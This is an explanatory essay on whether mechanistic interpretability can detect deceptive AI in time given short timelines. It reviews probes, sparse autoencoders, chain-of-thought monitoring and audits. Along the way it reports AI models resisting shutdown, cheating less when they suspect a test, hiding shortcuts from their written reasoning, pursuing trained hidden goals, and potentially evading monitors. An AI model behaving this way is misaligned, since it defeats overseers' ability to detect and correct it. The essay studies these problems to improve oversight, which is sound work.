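# Is mechanistic interpretability worth pursuing on short timelines?

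## What interpretability researchers do and why time matters

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that uses the numbers inside a neural network to explain its behaviour. Neural networks are programs built from many simple units, called neurons, and they underlie chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers hope that looking inside these systems will expose problems that ordinary testing misses. They worry most about a deceptive model, one that knowingly acts against its operators' wishes while appearing to comply.

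In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that interpretability will not reliably reveal deceptive AI. The same month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued for scaling the field down. Both arguments were responses to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published in April. Much of the disagreement is about time, because a research programme that needs ten years is of limited use if the systems it should check arrive in three.

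### Why a trained network is hard to read

Unlike ordinary software, a language model does not follow steps that a programmer wrote. Its developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly one neuron influences another. When a user enters a question, the network combines the text with those weights, layer after layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Anyone who has the model can print every weight and activation, but none of them is labeled with what it represents.

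For a time it seemed that researchers might be able to label a network's concepts neuron by neuron. Amodei recounts that between 2014 and 2020 researchers found neurons in image models that responded to cars or to wheels, and could trace how the car neuron used signals from neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found some neurons of this kind, but the great majority responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

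A toy network with four neurons shows how this can work. Suppose each concept switches on exactly two of the four. There are six ways to choose two neurons out of four, so the network has room for six concepts. Let "car" switch on neurons 1 and 2, "dog" neurons 2 and 3, and "music" neurons 1 and 4. A researcher who watches only neuron 2 sees it respond to both cars and dogs, and can make little sense of it. The concept shows up only in the pair of active neurons, so activations of (1, 1, 0, 0) mean "car". But if a text mentions both a dog and music, all four neurons switch on, including the pair for "car", even though there is no car. The scheme therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

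Researchers face the same puzzle in real models on a much larger scale. Anthropic identified more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether superposition is the right diagnosis. It revisits the best-known example, in which an image model appeared to store a car concept across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that example, now considers it a misreading because no later part of the network reads the combination back. In the toy network, this would be like seeing neurons 1 and 2 active together when nothing downstream uses the pair. From preliminary audits of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units examined have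 one main job, though the figure depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata offers the whole argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could study neurons directly instead of first untangling them, and the field's task would be much shorter than most people in it have assumed.

### The main tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. In the toy network, a probe for "car" could add the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and report a car whenever the sum exceeds 1.5. A car gives 2, while a dog or music alone gives 1. The text about a dog and music also gives 2, so the probe wrongly reports a car. Probes take little compute, but the researcher must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A probe also picks up correlations, so it may respond to something that merely accompanies the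 property.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no concept in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, which researchers then try to label. If *x* is the list of activations, the SAE looks for directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … and amounts *f*₁, *f*₂, … such that

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

In a common version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. A successful SAE for the toy network would have six directions, one per concept, and would describe (1, 1, 0, 0) as one unit of "car". It could not tell which concepts produced (1, 1, 1, 1), because three different pairs add up to that pattern. Some features that Anthropic found in real models are quite subtle. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, whether literal or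 figurative, and another for musical genres that express discontent.

Researchers can also change the activations by adding or subtracting a direction, called a steering vector, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. For example, adding (1, 1, 0, 0) at every step would push the toy network towards cars. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering offers some evidence of cause and effect, which a probe alone does not.

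A circuit is a small set of connected parts in a model that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

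Newer tools are meant to read a model's intermediate thoughts more directly. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine it in *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary prose, using a method called natural language autoencoders.

Black-box methods, by contrast, use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. They are easier to run and don't require a theory of what the activations mean. Amodei compares relying on them to detect deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but isn't reliable.

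Developments in 2026 have strengthened that worry. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A reader of the transcript therefore sees less of what the model computes. This strengthens the case for a substitute for reading transcripts, but it does not show that activations can provide one.

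### A broad and a narrow meaning

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) acknowledges that people use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. The broad sense covers any use of a model's weights and activations to explain its behaviour, while the narrow sense covers only reverse engineering, which builds up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

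Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda, describe two approaches that correspond roughly to this difference. Reverse engineering breaks a network into parts, proposes a function for each part and then tests the proposal. Concept-based work starts instead with a concept the researcher cares about, such as dishonesty, and looks for activity in the network that corresponds to it. Their review counts both as mechanistic interpretability.

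Hendrycks uses the narrow definition and contrasts mechanistic interpretability with representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining individual neurons or circuits. The choice of definition affects how one judges the field's record. For example, a company's probe that catches dangerous requests would be a success for mechanistic interpretability under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it would be a success for a competing approach and perhaps a reason to move money away from research on circuits.

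### Amodei's race

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wants interpretability to produce an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults in even a very advanced model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users talk it out of its safety rules. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the faults, and scan it again. Amodei advises great caution about training models directly on the scan's results, because this could teach them to pass the scan without removing the faults.

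In April 2025, Amodei was ready to "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach the MRI stage within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Amodei also thought powerful AI, pictured as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If AI arrives that early and the bet on interpretability is right, interpretability will reach the MRI stage at least three years too late. Amodei recommends more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years that they could use to advance interpretability. In Amodei's view, partial progress would still help, because each advance makes it somewhat easier to diagnose a model's problems.

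Anthropic set itself a nearer target, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen (2025) reported on the essay in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. The 2027 target seems inconsistent with the range of five to ten years for a full MRI, and Amodei does not explain the difference. Detecting most problems may be easier than a full MRI, or the target may have been an ambition and the longer range a forecast.

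Anthropic's later commitments have been more modest. In February 2026, as part of a wider goal, the company committed to using interpretability in its pre-release assessments so that it adds "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence of meeting this commitment by its October deadline, and warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before release. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that evidence from interpretability appeared in all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. It also retired the wider goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. Its new public list of goals includes none for interpretability and does not mention the 2027 target.

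The research agenda has also changed. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers now call the older aim ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic interpretability applies whatever method works to a chosen safety problem and measures success on a concrete task. Anthropic may still meet its target, but if it expected to detect most model problems within about a year, it would have had good reason to keep saying that.

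### How much time is left

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to transform the world, or to automate AI research, is about two to five years away. More people hold this view now than when Amodei wrote. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

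Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours in 2026. Patel concedes that AI has improved mostly at well-defined problems and much less at devising new theories. But on this argument, AI research consists largely of well-defined problems. For example, a laboratory can run an experiment to find out whether a change makes training more efficient.

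Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the resulting speed-up would be so large. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the disagreement is about how far a feedback loop can go before it stalls. In this loop, better AI would use a fixed stock of computing power more efficiently, which would produce still better AI. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that the loop leads to an intelligence explosion within three years, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of an explosion over the same period above 50% and considers the full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027.

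Some forecasts are shorter still. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of the view of Christiano, an alignment researcher: absent any slowdown, there is a one in three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. These people are not all forecasting the same event, so one cannot simply average their dates, but the spread still matters for interpretability. An MRI that arrives between 2030 and 2035 comes just in time at best on Patel's dates, but with five to ten years to spare on Erdil's median.

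### Three questions that need separate answers

Nanda's argument is mainly about whether interpretability can certify a model as safe. Certification means showing that a dangerous trait is absent, which requires confidence that the tools would have found the trait wherever it lay in the network. In the toy network, even a complete list of the six concepts leaves some activations ambiguous.

Interpretability results can be useful without meeting the much higher standard of certification. For example, a probe is useful if it catches some attacks that other filters miss. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize the field over whether it has produced useful results, and the answer depends partly on whether probes count as mechanistic interpretability.

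The case for putting another researcher or dollar into interpretability depends on whether they would do more good there than elsewhere. A field with good results may still be the wrong place for the next grant if it already has plenty of people or if a cheaper method would catch the same problems. Timelines matter most in this comparison. A funder who shares Patel's expectations has little reason to pay for a method that matures in 2033. A funder who shares Erdil's median can wait for it, but would still have to reserve some money for the 10–20% chance that the method would come too late.

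## Nanda's case that interpretability cannot prove a model honest

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, posted in May 2025, Nanda argues against his earlier view that anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest must look inside it. The reasoning behind that view was that a capable deceptive model can say whatever its operators want to hear, so good behaviour in tests proves little, while faking its internal computations seems much harder.

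Nanda still accepts part of this argument. In an interview with Robert Wiblin two months later, he said that if he were locked in a room and planning an escape, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. But he rejects the conclusion that interpretability can therefore make us sure that a model is honest. He calls the argument "an isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters correctly point out that black-box tests have deep flaws, but then assume that interpretability has none as serious.

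Nanda originally framed the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He edited it after a closer reading of Amodei's essay, which does not explicitly make that claim. He stood by the rest of the post, which also challenges the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

### Six reasons for doubt

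Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, though he says his argument does not depend on that figure.

His first reason is that researchers miss things. Superposition and SAE errors may keep part of what a model represents from ever appearing among the features, and researchers can mislabel the features they do find.

Nobody has an independent record of what a network is computing, so researchers judge their explanations by proxies of varying quality. Nanda gave Wiblin an example of how this goes wrong. Researchers in David Bau's group altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work suggested that they had added a much stronger association that overrode the stored fact, rather than editing the fact itself as it had seemed. If a user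 mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome".

Another difficulty is that models seem to contain some clean, readable structure along with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but he says he cannot be sure.

All this makes it very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive. Finding a mechanism for deception would be important, but researchers who don't find one may have missed it. Nanda asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before relaxing. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

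Scale is also a problem, since most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Nanda thinks researchers can solve this, but probably only by using language models for much of the work, and the mistakes those models make would add to the uncertainty. Finally, a clever enough model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot interpret them with the available tools.

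Better tools could reduce several of these problems, so the case depends heavily on how much the field can improve them. Nanda admits that he is forecasting research, which he calls "a highly questionable endeavour". He says a new way of training models, or a large workforce of AI researchers, could prove him wrong. He is also pessimistic about every other method, including black-box tests, which he does not expect to be highly reliable against superintelligence.

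### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows why it is so hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are deceptive, and that a test catches 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The test then clears 855 honest models and 20 deceptive ones, so passing it lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 2.3% (20 of 875).

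In general, if *p* is the chance of deception before the test, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

*P*(deceptive, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

To bring the chance down to 0.1%, a rough counterpart to Nanda's 99.9%, the test would have to catch about 99.1% of deceptive models. To confirm that rate, researchers would need to try the test on hundreds of models they already knew to be deceptive. The result also depends heavily on the share of models assumed to be deceptive. If that share were only 1%, the original test would leave a chance of about 0.2%, but nobody knows the true share.

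A second, much weaker test might catch only half of deceptive models, with the same 5% false-alarm rate. It would catch 10 of the 20 deceptive models that the original test missed if the two tests' errors were independent, but none of them if it caught only models that the original had already caught.

| What the model has passed | Deceptive models remaining | Honest models remaining | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
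|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The 80% test | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| The 80% test and a copy of it | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| The 80% test and an independent 50% test | 10 | 812 | 1.2% |
| A single 99.1% test | 0.9 | 855 | 0.1% |

This is why Nanda still values interpretability as a "de-correlated" signal, one whose mistakes differ from those of other methods. Even a mediocre probe is useful if it catches models that the other methods miss. But getting below 0.1% would take five independent 50% tests on top of the original one, and about a quarter of honest models would then fail at least one of the six. Independent tests are also hard to get. For example, a probe trained on labels from a transcript reader may repeat that reader's mistakes.

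At worst, a deceptive model passes a test as easily as an honest one, and then the result is no evidence of honesty. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this worry about the Claude 4 system card in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. The blogger doubted that the model was dangerous, but drew little of that confidence from the card, because a deceptive model might have produced the same observations.

### The jobs Nanda keeps for interpretability

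Nanda wants to combine imperfect safeguards, an approach often called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has holes in different places. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". Much of that help would come before superintelligence, when systems are powerful enough to be dangerous but probably much easier to check.

The clearest practical case for interpretability is monitoring, which means checking a model while people are using it. These checks run all the time, so they have to use little compute, as probes do. When a probe for a known danger fires, it can trigger a check that uses more compute, such as having a language model read the whole transcript. Nanda also thinks SAEs and related tools might be useful for slower audits that look for anything unexpected.

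Interpretability could also improve the tests that developers run before release. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better, and Nanda suggests using steering vectors to make it believe that it isn't. This problem has become more pressing since he wrote. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test in which Fable 5.2 cheats 7% of the time tells developers little about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and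 a way to change that belief by intervening on the model's internals would be valuable.

The remaining job is debugging strange behaviour. For example, if a model seems to be putting security holes into critical code, developers need to know whether it is malicious or confused. Nanda expects interpretability to be good at suggesting explanations that researchers can check by other means.

Nanda's own best-known case of debugging did not need interpretability. His team looked into reports that models were resisting shutdown while working through a list of maths problems. A colleague first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating shutdown as an obstacle to its task. The team then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance dropped to zero. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy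 mech interp techniques". The case supports his advice to try the simplest method first, and it suggests that debugging may require interpretability less often than his list implies.

### Objections from readers

Some readers who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong thought it too pessimistic. One asked why understanding 99.9% of a model would not be enough, since developers could run only the part they understood and so leave out any deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1%. This cleverly avoids having to prove a negative, because nobody has to find the circuit to remove it. But it needs an explanation complete enough to replace the model, and another reader answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of a model that they address. There was also a worry that an SAE's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact sizes of its features,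 so a reconstruction that runs well may still contain things nobody has understood. The proposal would answer Nanda if someone could carry it out, but it offers little to anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

A reader raised a different objection, citing results from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which simple probes seemed to detect strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that his forecast already allowed for such results. He would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations, though he thought they might do so on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

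Later work supports his caution, partly because a probe can do well on a single accuracy score and still miss much of the deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini, Google's model, working as an agent. Given one record with falsification and one without, the best probe scored the falsified one higher about 98% of the time. But when set to flag only 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught just 18.9%. If these rates roughly applied to whole models in the invented example, a pass would lower the chance of deception from 10% to 4.7% at the 2% setting, and only to 8.3% at the 1% setting.

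The experiment's design is another reason for caution. The researchers replayed Gemini's records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probes to that model's activations. The probes were therefore detecting signs of falsification in what Gemini had written and done, without access to Gemini's own activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), another study of lie detection, uses the same kind of overall score as its main measure. It acknowledges that a working lie detector needs a strict limit on false alarms and leaves that problem to future work.

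Other readers thought Nanda had conceded too little to the original argument. One wrote that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no black-box test can tell them apart. The same reader added that two models that behaved safely on every possible input would both be safe, so the danger lies in inputs the testers never tried. Looking inside a model is therefore valuable because it might show how the model would behave in situations nobody can stage, such as a real opportunity to seize power. This is a good reason to want internal evidence, but it does not make that evidence reliable. Another reader noted that a search for hostile thoughts inside a model would miss one that harms people while believing it is helping them.

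A related worry is that research on black-box methods may overstate how far we can trust what a commercial model says about itself. Researchers have had some success simply asking models about their hidden goals, but companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had tried to list black-box ideas that might work despite the pressure to sound friendly.

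A reader who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are scheming, asked what anyone would do with internal evidence of deception. Developers might need to convince others that a model is deceptive, or to keep using one they already know is deceptive, and this reader doubted that interpretability would help much with either. Another reader replied that showing a model thinking about bioengineering while it writes a cake recipe could be persuasive. It might be, but a sceptical executive could reasonably ask whether the feature was labelled correctly, and the researchers would have no known right answer to check the label against. The shutdown case suggests that behaviour is easier to argue from, because anyone could change the prompt and see the resistance disappear. Internal evidence will probably persuade people most when it helps researchers find behaviour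 that they can then reproduce.

### Is written reasoning the easier option?

Nanda wrote that interpretability is probably not his first choice for early transformative systems. He considered monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, to be "lower hanging fruit". The main reason, he told Wiblin, is that a model with about 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps in a row before it has to produce a word, and in practice it manages more like 5 or 10. Writing lets it save an intermediate result and start another run of steps from there. A plan that needs many steps should therefore leave traces in the text, even if the text is not a faithful record of everything the model computes.

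OpenAI had already published evidence for this. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

Nanda also warned that this kind of monitoring was "very fragile", and Google has since provided an example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with cheating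 became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. A reader of the transcripts would have caught many of them, so Nanda's ranking still holds. But anyone who took the drop in cheating talk as progress would have been wrong, because actual cheating seems to have increased. Developers can avoid penalizing the reasoning in this way, though Google did it by accident. Google's figures don't show whether a probe would have caught the silent shortcuts. The penalty applied to the text and not to any probe, so a probe might have kept working and provided the kind of independent check that Nanda's portfolio needs.

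The reader who works on AI control raised a deeper objection, that the models that most need watching may reason in an internal code people cannot read. OpenAI has since taken a step in that direction. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that the company's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which generally means passing activations through the same layers several times before the model produces its next word. This weakens Nanda's reason for expecting long plans to show up in the text, since the model can take more steps between words. In *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz wrote that nobody had yet observed this to be an issue with Astra in practice, but pointed out how carefully worded that statement was. Lindsey later reported that OpenAI had found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Nanda's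 preference for transcripts thus depends on a feature of today's models that a company can weaken in its next release.

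## Hendrycks's case for scaling the field down, and the replies

Nanda doubts that interpretability can certify a model as safe, but he still wants it as one safeguard among several. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that it is worth much. They argue that models are too complex to explain neuron by neuron, and that over a decade of attempts has brought "roughly nonexistent" returns. These two claims are independent, since researchers could find useful tools while pursuing an impossible goal, or make little progress toward an achievable one.

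### Are models too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what someone does neuron by neuron. In such systems, huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part shows, so scientists look for higher-level patterns. The same seems to hold for AI models, which often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers.

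Size is another obstacle. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. If it captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model instead.

Researchers can still write a rough summary, but it will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones that a safety team needs to know about. For example, "the model refuses to help with weapons" might be true of nearly every request but not of one disguised as a translation exercise.

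Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers the complexity argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. This is only partly convincing, because people designed the training procedure but not the computations it produced. Still, AI researchers have much better access to what they study than biologists do. They can read every activation, repeat a run, and change one number to see what happens.

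An explanation also doesn't have to be short. Biologists' knowledge of the cell fills libraries, and people look up the part they need. If compression loses the unusual cases, this is just as much a problem for representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks prefers, because a single direction for "honesty" is a drastic summary of how a model handles the truth.

Leo Gao of OpenAI offers more direct evidence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another major type of component. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, they replace all activations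 outside it with their averages and see whether the model still shows the behaviour.

Gao's team trained new models to be sparse, with few connections, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote and guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the result shows only that a network can be made readable, not that Claude or GPT-6 can be read. Gao also says the field has far to go, since every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers have devised.

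One reader who replied to the essay thought that full understanding was unattainable even in principle, because a capable model contains more detail than any person can hold. Gao might answer that a person only needs to keep in mind the detail relevant to one question. But the reader argued that, to be certain of the answer, that person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. In practice, when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. The reader saw little reason to keep calling the work ambitious if Gao's side settles for answers that are probably right.

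The complexity argument is a strong objection to certification, and it resembles Nanda's point about proving a negative. It matters much less when researchers want to know why a model did one strange thing, because they can test a partial answer by changing something and watching the behaviour. The argument therefore makes complete understanding look very unlikely soon, but we can't use it to judge whether partial understanding is useful.

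Another reader defended ambitious work by arguing that a "promising" agenda should mean one that could produce useful results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. On short timelines, that defence depends almost entirely on the AI labour.

### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their claim about returns with five main cases.

| Method | What researchers tried to do | What went wrong, according to the article |
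|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization (from 2015) | Find what activates individual neurons in image models | Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and typical images are abstract and hard to read |
| Saliency maps | Highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision | In a 2020 study, the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values |
| BERT illusion (2021) | Find the sentences that most activate one neuron in BERT, a language model | A convincing pattern in one dataset vanished in another |
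| Chinchilla circuit (2023) | Find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that carry out one task | It took months, and the parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as a few readable features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

These failures are real, and the BERT case is especially worrying because researchers still label features partly by looking at the texts that activate them most. But the list is less damaging to mechanistic interpretability than it looks. Saliency maps only highlight parts of the input, so they fall outside the article's narrow definition of the field. The "simple baseline" that beat SAEs was a linear probe, so under the broad definition the last row includes a success for the field as well as a failure.

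### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

That result came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a task that people outside interpretability care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They expected an SAE to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

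The team used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

The linear probe scored the harmful prompt higher about 99.9% of the time when given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors that combined more features came close to the probe on familiar prompts but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

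The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reconstructions had evidently lost some of the information that the probe needed.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two groups of training prompts very well, because only the harmless group contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also catch such flaws.

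Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the results that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts. But he thought that losing to simple baselines should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, and he did not count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. Nanda's team replied that the probing test was just one of several disappointments, and that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

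Later work has also found that SAEs can fail at their basic task of finding features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features behind them. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend a narrower role for SAEs in *Position*, arguing that they are good at discovering unknown concepts, though they may be poor at acting on known ones.

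The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article says that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website says only that its researchers were deprioritising SAEs. The website version is right about the decision in March. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising "fundamental SAE research for the moment", would keep SAEs as a tool, and would explore other ways to interpret models. By December the team had given up on complete reverse engineering, which is close to what the newsletter described.

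### Has it helped with safety?

Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has brought no improvements. In 2013, researchers used a new method of explaining image models to design a state-of-the-art classifier. That made AI more capable, but Potts conceded in August 2025 that there was still no safety success story to point to. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit.

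One candidate already existed in March 2025, when Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

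The successful teams also had the training data, so this result is weaker evidence for studying a model's internals than it looks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small fraction of that data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Marks agrees that searching the data by meaning was a good baseline. The experiment shows that SAEs can help uncover a hidden goal, but not that they were needed. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such documents behind, in which case the search would fail, and nobody knows whether the SAE would do better.

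The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example, because the results of ordinary testing were hard to trust. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked over 80% of the time that the situation might be a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

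Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this awareness. They picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being tested or being in a fictional situation. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. They made one of these four by taking the activations at the end of a sentence saying the assistant was undergoing testing and subtracting those at the end of a similar sentence saying it was talking with a user. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn.

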